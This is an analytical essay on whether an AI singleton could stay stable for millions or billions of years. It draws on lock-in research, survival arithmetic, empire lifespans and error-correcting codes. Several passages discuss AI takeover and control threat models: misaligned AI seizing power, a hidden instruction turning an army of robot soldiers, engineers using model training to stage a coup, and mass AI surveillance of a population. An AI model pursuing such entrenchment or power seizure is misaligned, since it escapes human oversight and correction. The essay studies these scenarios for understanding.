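# Long-run stability of an AI singleton

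## What is an AI singleton, and what would make it stable?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. In an AI singleton, that agency is an AI system or an institution that AI systems run. No singleton has ever existed on Earth. People who study the long-term future are interested in AI singletons because an AI, unlike a human ruler, does not have to age, die or hand power to an heir. Some of them think an AI singleton could last for millions of years or far longer.

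People tend to confuse the claims that lasting stability is feasible, that it is likely, and that it would be good. The most detailed work on the subject argues only that it is feasible.

### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Other agencies count as threats only if they are within reach, so two agencies too far apart ever to affect each other can both be singletons. A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens are within reach of it.

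The definition of a singleton leaves its form almost entirely open. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. A moral code could also serve as a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect and punish defectors, since holdouts would then find it in their interest to join. So could a set of fundamental values, if all advanced cultures came to share it.

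A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Some might administer everything through one bureaucracy, but others could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as public security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might even deliberately create internal diversity if that served its goals. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

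Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. The definition can make this claim look more plausible than it is, because a singleton that can by definition prevent every threat to itself seems unable to fall. It is more sensible to read the two powers in the definition as describing the agency at a particular time, and to ask whether it would keep them. Bostrom's condition also covers only challengers from within. A singleton could end because its goals changed, it made a serious mistake, or it ran out of energy, and closer surveillance of the population would not help with any of these.

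Bostrom also puts forward the "singleton hypothesis", that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and judges it more likely true than not. The main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might speed up that trend, and cryptography might slow it down. These considerations bear mainly on whether a singleton will form, rather than on how long one would survive.

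Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but that a bad one would escape the pressures that states face today. When a state stagnates, rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers can use better-run neighbours as a model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, which would make it hard to correct and also help it last.

### Rulers, institutions and values

If an order founded this century is "still in charge" a million years from now, that could mean that the same ruler survives, as one mind or as copies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill illustrates this case by imagining that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to closely imitate his personality, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. It could also mean that the institution survives while everyone in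 it changes, as a constitution outlives the people who drafted it. Or it could mean that the values survive any number of changes of office-holder and constitution.

An undying ruler would not necessarily keep its values or its power. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it rots. Values can also outlast the order that first carried them. MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have been early beneficiaries of this, since their liberal values have persisted in modified form for some 250 years and AI-enforced institutions could carry them much further.

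MacAskill thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. That seems right when judging how good the future will be. But a singleton lasts only if its institution does, and values matter here because they can affect whether the institution survives. If its AI agents gradually develop different goals, they may end up fighting each other. An institution can also be kept fixed while its values are deliberately left open. For example, a constitution could be secure against coups and still allow voters to amend it.

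### What counts as lock-in

People usually call an outcome that has become very hard to undo "lock-in", but they disagree about what the term means. In *The precipice*, a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". He is mainly concerned with bad cases: extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

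In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. They avoid defining lock-in as "impossible to change" because that leaves open who would be doing the changing. For example, an AI ruler might be able to rewrite its constitution tomorrow but have been designed never to want to. Whether change is impossible in that case depends on which options the ruler is taken to have, which is hard to settle. Under the uncertainty definition, the constitution is locked in, since nobody should expect it to change. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled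 view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains willing to think again.

MacAskill calls their definition the best available but prefers to drop the term, because no sharp line separates "notable" from modest uncertainty. He uses "persistent path-dependence" instead, for effects that could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. He wants to include cases such as either the United States or China becoming the world's dominant power after superintelligence arrives, because that victory could shape everything afterwards even if the winner's form of government later changed beyond recognition. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses a stricter sense, in which things like who holds power or which ideologies dominate stay fixed indefinitely,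 "plausibly for billions of years". Karnofsky's version is the closest to what a stable singleton would be.

Lock-in in the broader sense can happen without a singleton. Human extinction is one example. *AGI and Lock-in* gives another, in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions. This makes global coordination permanently impossible, which locks in the absence of a singleton. Even a singleton that broke up after ruling for a thousand years might have locked in a great deal by then.

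### The case that stability is feasible

The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, is that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, it will be technically possible to stabilize many features of society for millions or even trillions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that the stabilized features could take many different forms, depending on what happens early on.

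They set this against four rival pictures of the far future:

- Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure spreads intelligent life through the stars and drives it toward maximal reproductive fitness.
- Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one particular goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- The choices of intelligent beings stay deeply unpredictable, so that at no date could anyone foresee what they will do over the following thousand years.

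The long-run outcome is already more or less settled if civilization is headed for extinction, Darwinian convergence or moral convergence, and it will never be settled if the future is permanently unpredictable. Finnveden and colleagues hold that the outcome is not yet settled but could be fairly soon. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but allow that one could reasonably argue for any of the other three as the probable end-point. This is consistent with their own view, because it may be possible to lock a society into many different forms even if nearly every society would otherwise drift toward the same one.

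They argue that AGI would make it possible to store detailed specifications of values without losing information, and that with enough investment, people could then build AI-based institutions that pursue those values faithfully. They also argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. They call this a "dominant institution", meaning one that has uncontested economic and military power, can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals, and tries to keep its power. Much of what people mean by an AI singleton fits this description, though Bostrom's term is broader.

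The storage of values and the defence against outside disruption seem "solid" to them. They are less certain about building AI that shares an institution's goals and keeps sharing them, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely, and a society willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most of the occasions on which values change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and their cautious estimate is at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

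All these numbers describe what could be done. They depend on the assumptions that an institution already dominates the world and that its founders have aligned AI, meaning that it has the goals they intended. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly do not examine whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI had taken over. An AI singleton that seized power for itself therefore falls partly outside their case, although it too would need copies and successors that shared its goals.

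They offer only brief considerations about likelihood. One is that if each year brings a fixed chance of entering a stable state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. At one chance in a thousand a year, the probability passes 99% in under 5,000 years. This argument works only if the chance does not dwindle and if the stable states really are stable, and whether they are is the question at issue.

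Hanson questions how likely lock-in is, because a power would have to both keep its values constant and take over the world. Hanson thinks only "foom", a sudden runaway in which one AI outstrips all of humanity combined, comes close to making this possible, and doubts that it will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe two slower routes to a global government: one country or coalition could outgrow the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger joint rule to manage very fast technological change. If either route is possible, Hanson's doubts about foom are a weaker reason to think lock-in unlikely. Hanson's point about immortality has little bearing on the feasibility claim, which relies on checking and resetting AI agents and assumes dominance.

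### The arithmetic of lasting

How reliable would an order have to be to last a million years? Statisticians answer such questions with a hazard rate, here the chance per year that a regime ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of surviving to time T is

S(T) = exp(−hT).

Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that a constant hazard is "memoryless", meaning that something's chance of surviving any further period doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual hazard h multiplied by the number of years T must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so h must be about 7 in 10 million per year.

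A regime with a 1% chance of falling per century has less than one chance in 10^43 of lasting a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate from Ord's earlier book that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. Held constant, that risk alone would leave a 37% chance of surviving a million years. For an AI regime to have even odds of lasting that long, its total risk from all causes would have to be lower than humanity's present risk from asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues.

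Nobody knows what h would be, and this uncertainty changes the estimated chance of survival. Suppose h is constant but equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 1% a year. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 1 in 10,000, vastly larger than the exp(−5000) given by the average hazard of 0.5%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that h is close to zero. Ord shows that the survival probability keeps this long tail only if hazards arbitrarily close to zero are possible; if h certainly exceeds some minimum, the probability eventually decays exponentially. A forecast for a singleton therefore depends more on how likely its hazard is to be near zero than on its average hazard.

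The hazard need not stay constant, either. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which the leaders of a world government at first secure their power for only 10 years, use those years to make it very likely that they will keep it for another 20, and use those 20 to secure a further 40. A regime that could not have planned for a million years at the outset might still last that long. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that founders would not have to commit all the resources for stability up front, have all the technology at the start, or decide at once exactly what to preserve.

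Suppose each doubling of the regime's age carries a 1% risk of collapse. Growing from 10 years old to a trillion years old takes about 37 doublings, so the regime's chance of lasting that long is 0.99^37, or about 69%. Between ages 10 and 20, its yearly risk of collapse is around 0.1%. If the risk stayed at that level, the regime's chance of survival would fall below 50% after about 700 years.

The 1% is purely illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to it:

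| Risk per doubling of age | Chance of reaching a million years | Chance of reaching a billion | Chance of reaching a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| 2% | 71% | 58% | 47% |
| 5% | 42% | 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 17% | 6% | 2% |

Equal risk per doubling is also a generous assumption. The first doubling takes ten years and the last takes about half a trillion, so the yearly risk has to fall in inverse proportion to the regime's age. Ord distinguishes a causal gain in robustness from an evidential one. If a regime of unknown quality survives for centuries, that is evidence that it is robust, even if nothing about it has improved, because a fragile regime would probably have fallen by then. MacAskill's mechanism requires a causal gain, in which the risk itself falls because rulers use the time they have gained to make themselves harder to remove.

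A regime that faces a fixed risk per doubling, however small, has no chance of lasting for ever. If the risk instead halves at every doubling, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 2%, so the regime has about a 98% chance of never ending. In *Survival Strategies*, David Eubanks (2008) works out how copying could make the risk fall fast enough. In his example, someone stores data on one drive in the first year and adds just one more each year. Each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner rebuilds failed drives from the survivors. The data then has about a 29% chance of lasting for ever.

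It is enough only if the drives fail independently. Eubanks adds that any constant yearly chance of destroying every copy at once reduces the long-run odds of survival to zero. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and over these timescales it matters more than any other kind. A fixed hazard of one in a billion per year would lower a regime's chance of surviving a million years by about 0.1%, but its chance of surviving a trillion years would be only exp(−1000). This may help explain why Finnveden and colleagues are much more confident about millions of years than about trillions. The dangers they single out for the longer span are aliens and unforeseen physical events, and a regime cannot reduce those risks to near zero by making its agents more loyal.

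## Why did long-lived empires fall, and would an AI regime escape the same causes?

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs a hazard rate of about 7 in 10 million per year. No human state has come close. Empires have lasted about 300 years on average, so their hazard rate is roughly 1 in 300 per year, nearly 5,000 times too high.

Because the gap is so large, an AI regime could avoid most of what usually brings states down and still not last. Suppose several independent causes add up to the annual hazard of 1 in 300, and an AI regime removes 99% of it. The regime would then last about 30,000 years on average. To have even odds of reaching a million years, it would have to remove about 99.98% of the hazard without adding any new dangers.

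### How long states have lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, with an average of about 220 years. This pattern arises when the risk of collapse doesn't change with age, so an empire that had stood for five centuries was about as likely to fall in the next year as one that had stood for ten years.

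Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and again found a roughly exponential distribution. The average lifespan was 298 years, the median 210 and the standard deviation 310. This is a close match, since an exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its average and a median 69% as large. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the exponential curve (p = 0.71), though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right. The test is also lenient because the curve's average was estimated from the same data.

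An old empire is no safer than a young one. Ciliberti attributes this to competition with neighbours that also keep adapting, which means an empire has to keep improving just to hold its place. Biologists call this the "Red Queen" effect.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They applied survival analysis, which is used to study deaths in living things and failures in machines, to 324 premodern states and to 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of world history. In both datasets, according to an article on the website Resilience, the risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions could wear states down.

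These results disagree only about a state's first 200 years. After that, the risk in Scheffer's data levels off and is constant too. Which result holds for the early years may depend on how researchers decide when a state begins and ends. In Ciliberti's data, for example, the Roman and Byzantine empires are one entity, but every Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

Pooling many states can also hide ageing. If some states are sturdy and others fragile, the fragile ones fall first, and the survivors look safer as a group even if each is slowly weakening. This could make the risk of collapse look constant when each state's risk rises with age, but it could not produce the rising risk that Scheffer and colleagues found. Their result therefore deserves some extra weight, though it isn't decisive. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found a constant risk using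 data from Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors.

An AI singleton would be more likely to last if Arbesman and Ciliberti are right. Having no rivals might save it if empires fall because their rivals keep improving, but not if states weaken from within. Neither result is a precedent for MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", which requires the risk of collapse to fall as a regime gets older.

States have lasted 326 years on average, but "mega-empires" of over a million square kilometres have lasted only 155, according to *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp 2025), a history of societal collapse. Kemp also points out that most states did not end in societal collapse. Often a new dynasty or conqueror took over, and much of the old language, law and culture carried on. Datasets of state lifespans therefore measure how long institutions last, and values may last longer.

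### Foreign enemies

Foreign conquest is the cause of collapse that a singleton would most clearly remove, because it would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before losing a world war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of premodern states in which 30% fell to internal crises and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real empires fell in the same proportions, removing conquest would raise their average lifespan from 300 years to about 1,000.

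In the simulation, though, the larger a state grew, the fewer rivals could invade it and the more likely it was to suffer an internal crisis. All of the largest simulated empires fell to internal crises, and a singleton would be larger than any of them. The crises came when a growing population filled up the elite positions. The modeller built that mechanism in, so the result is not independent evidence that large states fail from within. An AI regime could also avoid this problem, since it could decide how many officials to create and wouldn't have to make them ambitious.

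Foreign countries can weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports his conclusion that totalitarianism could become far more stable, perhaps permanent, if no other kind of government existed for comparison. A singleton's subjects could still read about past societies or imagine better ones, unless the regime stopped them.

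### Death and succession

Every human ruler dies, and the next one may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. According to *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Caplan estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

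In an analysis that *AGI and Lock-in* cites, Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators rule for about 12 years on average, so this is an increase of about a third. Most of them lose power in some other way before old age would end their rule.

Caplan's claim about succession is compatible with Sandberg's estimate, because Caplan describes what changes a regime's ideology and Sandberg describes how long one person holds office. A state can survive many changes of ruler. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of 10 years. At that rate, an empire that lasted 300 years would have had about 20 emperors.

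They do conflict over Stalin, who died in 1953. Caplan's 80% chance of Stalin still ruling in 2018 implies a hazard of about 1 in 290 per year, almost the same as an average empire's. If Stalin had instead faced the constant risk of a dictator who lasts 16 years on average, the chance would be about 2%. The true chance is probably well above 2%, because dictators are most at risk early on and Stalin had long since got rid of his rivals. But even Caplan's figure is far from long-term stability, since at 1 in 290 per year the chance of ruling for 10,000 years is about 1 in 10^15.

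Ageing may matter more now than it did for earlier dictators. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Better medicine could explain this, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power.

An AI ruler would not age, and backup copies would protect it from accidents and assassins. It would still face a version of the succession problem each time it built a more capable system to replace itself. If humans stayed in charge of the AI, human succession would also remain a problem, unless medicine ended ageing.

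### New technology that favours new values

*AGI and Lock-in* explains how inventions can change a society's values without anyone planning it. Groups whose values suit the new conditions gain influence, and other people copy what works. In the paper's examples, farming brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably weakened egalitarian values, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

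Foreign competition is a large part of why states struggle to suppress inventions. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton could suppress an invention without worrying that a foreign rival would use it.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that once one coalition is dominant and can produce any number of loyal AI agents, a new invention is unlikely to let a weak faction with different values win. AI agents might also be willing to use whatever methods work best, regardless of their final goals, in which case new technology would favour particular values less than it does among humans. After technological maturity, there would be no major inventions left to threaten the regime.

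But the years before maturity could be more dangerous than any in history. AI can think much faster than people, so it could speed up invention and politics. Suppose a century's worth of wars, inventions and power struggles happened every year. An annual risk of 1 in 300 would then become about 1 in 3. Finnveden and colleagues think human leaders might have to make their societies much more stable just to keep power and stay safe during their own lifetimes. That would give them a motive to build a lasting regime, but they might not succeed in time.

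### Coups by essential supporters

Rulers rely on soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. A coup succeeds when enough of these people join it or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did all of this work, humans could not bring the regime down by withdrawing support.

Whether that would make the regime safer depends on how reliable the AI systems are. In a human army, plotters have to win over officers one by one, and any officer might report them. If every robot soldier ran a copy of the same model, a hidden instruction or a shared flaw could turn the whole army at once. More soldiers would give no protection against this kind of common-cause failure.

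Automation could also make a coup possible for a much smaller group. A general needs thousands of people to obey, but a few engineers who controlled the model's training might need nobody else. An AI regime could defend itself by having several different models check one another, but it would then have to keep them all loyal.

### Revolt and the cost of watching everyone

Popular revolt may have been a weaker threat to rulers than people often suppose. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, thinks the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators when he argued that they must follow public opinion or face overthrow. But revolts sometimes succeed. Kemp describes how a small uprising against China's Han dynasty grew until rebels took the capital and ended the dynasty within five years.

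*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) offers a possible explanation for such sudden falls. In its mathematical model, factions choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. States in the model are least stable when their leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test the model, so they checked how much the results depended on their assumptions.

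If the model is right, a regime shouldn't take a long calm as proof that it is safe. But a faction has little reason to rebel if it cannot win, and an automated army could make winning close to impossible for humans, however angry they became. Factions among the AI systems would be more dangerous, because they would control the weapons.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant regime could also have the resources to spot threats before they grew, because its AI agents could far outnumber humans. It might only need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own.

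A rough calculation suggests that the computing needed to read everything people say and write would be affordable. If 8 billion people each speak and write a total of 20,000 words a day, they produce about 58 quadrillion words a year. If an AI model could read a million words for 10 cents, reading them all would cost about $6 billion a year, or less than a hundredth of 1% of world output. The word count and the price are both assumptions, but even at a hundred times that price, the cost would be around half of 1%.

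The regime would find it harder to record people's words than to read them, because recording would take microphones almost everywhere. Analysing video would also need far more computing than analysing text. Even if the system wrongly flagged each person only once every ten years, it would produce more than 2 million false alarms a day. Human police could not investigate that many cases, though a large enough force of AI agents might.

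MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that a post-AGI dictatorship might not need surveillance. Most of its population would probably be AI systems, and the regime could design them to support it. It might also be able to choose the preferences of future human children. But a regime that stopped watching its population would rely entirely on having designed its subjects correctly, and might not notice a mistake until they had organized against it.

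### Inequality, taxes and the environment

Kemp thinks states usually create the conditions for their own collapse. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes how elites compete for status and take more and more from everyone else. When a rebellion, a change in the climate or some other shock eventually comes, the elites handle it badly because they are so concerned with keeping power. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement that arose in what is now Turkey around 9,000 years ago, economists estimate that a standard measure of inequality doubled over three centuries. People abandoned the site within a few more centuries.

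The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, similarly says that outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on what is going on inside a society (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

Ciliberti puts more weight on the shocks themselves. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they fell. Ciliberti concludes that a rare outside event, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis, is the more likely cause of a large empire's collapse. This is weak evidence against Kemp, because Ciliberti measured an empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered, and inequality could grow for a century without changing that number.

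An AI regime would remove some of these strains. It wouldn't need to tax farmers to pay soldiers if machines did the farming and the fighting. It could be rich enough to give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to itself. Its AI officials would not have to care about status, although any humans at the top probably still would.

An AI regime would still need energy and raw materials, and it could damage the environment it relied on if it kept growing. Unlike ancient empires, it would also depend on factories to make and repair its computers. Its rules and software could become more complicated over the centuries, as human bureaucracies do, until even its own agents had trouble predicting the effects of a change.

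### Firms, cities and software

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objected that firms, cities and software have no natural lifespan but still change or decay. The evidence on firms fits this. *The mortality of companies* gives two reasons why older firms might be more likely to fail. They may accumulate rules and stale relationships that make them less agile, or the world may change in ways that make their specialized skills less useful. But an exponential curve describes the lifespans of firms quite well, as it does for empires in Ciliberti's data. This means that firms have no maximum age and that their risk of failing is roughly the same however old they are.

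Software is a closer comparison, since an AI regime would run on it. A program does not wear out, but an exact copy of one from 1995 can be useless today because the hardware, the operating system and people's needs have all changed. Programs that people keep updating can instead become so tangled after years of patches that nobody fully understands them.

Unlike any of these organizations, an AI regime could restore an earlier copy of its decision-makers and ask whether the current ones have drifted from the regime's original goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Programmers can already restore old software, but they decide what it should do, and they usually want it to change.

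Restoring an AI from a saved copy is a good answer to the worry that its values will change, but a weaker answer to the worry about decay. A restored copy would have its old goals but also outdated knowledge. The regime could keep its environment fixed so that old copies still worked, but it would give up a lot of progress. Or it could teach each restored copy about the present, and what the copy learned might change its values. Hanson doubts that an AI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

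### What a sample of human regimes can show

Kemp argues that ancient collapses are still relevant because the modern world is an intensified version of the ancient one, and because the human psychology behind war and collapse has not changed. This argument is reasonable for today's states but applies less to a regime whose soldiers and officials are not human. However, humans might well found such a regime and run it through its most dangerous early years.

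Finnveden and colleagues conclude only that past instability isn't strong evidence against future stability. That seems right, because each of the main historical causes of collapse depends at least partly on something an AI singleton might not have, such as foreign rivals, mortal leaders or human soldiers. No state in these datasets has ruled the whole world, and none could copy its officials.

But historical data could not show that such a regime would last, either. A sample of 324 states with an average lifespan of 326 years covers about 100,000 years in total. Even if none of those states had fallen, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of falling was below about 3 in 100,000 per year. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a risk around 40 times lower than that.

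An AI regime could escape every familiar cause of collapse and still be unlikely to last a million years. If it remained exposed to one rare cause that accounts for a thousandth of the historical hazard, it would have only about a 4% chance of lasting that long. A cause that rare would probably not appear even once among 324 states, so historians might not know it exists.

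## Could its goals and records survive for billions of years without corruption?

Even if an AI regime avoided every danger that brought down earlier states, it could still fail because its records decayed. It would store its laws, its goals and the minds of its decision-makers as data. Cosmic rays flip bits in computer memory, disks lose their magnetism, and every machine eventually wears out. Engineers have good ways to protect data from such random damage, even over a billion years, but much weaker ways to protect it from a fault that damages every copy at once.

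### Repairing a record by majority vote

The simplest protection is to keep an odd number of copies of each bit, compare them regularly, and reset any copy that disagrees with the majority. An error then becomes permanent only if more than half of the copies flip between two repairs.

Suppose a regime wants to keep a record of 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, for a billion years. It repairs the record once a year, and each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between repairs, which is far worse than real hardware. With 21 copies, the regime loses a bit only if at least 11 copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about

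C(21, 11) × 0.001^11 ≈ 3.5 × 10^−28,

where C(21, 11) is the number of ways to choose 11 copies out of 21. With 10^15 bits and a billion years, there are 10^24 occasions on which this could happen. The chance of even one uncorrected error is therefore about 0.035%.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a year | Record after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^−6 | Completely scrambled |
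| 7 | 3 × 10^−11 | About 3% of bits wrong |
| 11 | 5 × 10^−16 | About 460 million bits wrong |
| 15 | 6 × 10^−21 | About 6,400 bits wrong |
| 19 | 9 × 10^−26 | 9% chance of any error |
| 21 | 3 × 10^−28 | 0.035% chance of any error |

Each extra pair of copies makes a loss 250 to 300 times less likely, so a few more copies are enough for much longer periods. With 23 copies, the chance of any error over a trillion years would be about 0.13%.

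*AGI and Lock-in* refers readers to a similar calculation for a petabyte, which is eight times as much data. The calculation assumes daily repairs and an error rate reported for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. Three copies would leave a million or more errors after a billion years, but five copies would have a 99.99% chance of leaving none. Five are enough because each bit is nearly 70 million times less likely to flip between repairs than in the first example.

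A regime would not have the resources to store many copies of everything it ever computed, but it would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as its constitution and the minds of its chief decision-makers.

### More efficient codes

Repeating every bit 21 times is wasteful. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the noisy-channel theorem, which applies to storing a message as well as to sending one. Every noisy medium has a certain capacity. If people store data at any rate below that capacity, they can make the chance of an error as small as they like by encoding the data in long enough blocks. When each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity per stored bit is

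C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 this is about 0.989, so in principle the record needs only a little over 1% of extra space.

Long blocks help because the number of flips in them is predictable. In a block of a million bits, about 1,000 will flip each year, and the number will almost never exceed 1,400. Engineers can add check bits, each calculated from many data bits, that let a computer find and reverse up to 1,400 flips, wherever they occur. With a standard family of codes, the check bits take up about 3% of the block. The chance of an uncorrected error in a billion years would then be less than one in a trillion. Shannon's theorem doesn't explain how to construct the best codes, but according to *AGI and Lock-in*, today's codes come close to the theoretical limit.

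### Computing with parts that fail

An AI regime has to compute reliably as well as store records. Even repairing a record takes some computation, because a circuit has to find the majority value among the copies, and that circuit can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to get reliable answers from a machine whose parts all sometimes fail.

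His first design runs each calculation on three machines and passes on the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the voting circuit fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the machines are wrong 5% of the time and the voting circuit fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 1.7% of the time. More rounds of voting can bring the error rate close to 1%, but never below the voting circuit's own failure rate. If voting circuits fail one time in six or more, the answers eventually become no better than coin flips. The design is also impractical, because each further step in a calculation triples the hardware. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10^76 times as many parts.

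Von Neumann's second design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. A bundle counts as "yes" if nearly all its wires are on and as "no" if nearly all are off. Errors build up as signals pass through the machine, so it needs extra circuits to reduce them. In the simplest version, each of these circuits takes three wires at random from the bundle and outputs the majority value. If 10% of the wires were wrong before this step, only about 3% would be wrong after it.

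Von Neumann found that if parts fail once in 200 operations, bundles of about 20,000 wires would meet almost any practical demand. In his example, a machine with 10 trillion parts, each acting ten times a second, would need bundles of about 28,000 wires to run for 10,000 years between serious errors. Based on an extrapolation from his figures, it would need bundles of about 34,000 wires to run for a billion years between such errors.

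The bundles grow slowly because each added wire cuts the chance of failure by a roughly constant factor. A calculation of w operations needs about w log w operations in its protected form, so going from 10^20 operations to 10^40 only requires doubling the redundancy. Von Neumann gave only a heuristic argument for this formula, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it, according to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986).

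Pippenger also showed that for almost all functions the extra hardware is only a constant multiple of the original, however large the calculation. For some functions, the multiple must grow with the logarithm of the calculation's size. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (1990) proves this for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had published a proof in 1977, but it appears to be wrong.

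The same approach works for an entire computer. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) starts from a proof that memories made only of unreliable components can store information reliably and extends the proof to a machine that also operates on that information.

### When error correction fails

These methods require discrete data. A circuit can reset a slightly weakened 1 to exactly 1, but it can't tell from a continuous value that has drifted what the original was. The requirement is easy to meet because almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers, and a digital computer can simulate an analog one as precisely as its users want.

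The regime also has to keep repairing its 21 copies, and each repair uses a little energy. If it stopped for a century, about 500 million bits would be wrong when it started again.

The most doubtful assumption is that faults are independent. Von Neumann assumed that every part always has the same chance of failing, regardless of its age or history, and he called this unrealistic. He also warned that in circuits with feedback, a machine could store errors and keep repeating them.

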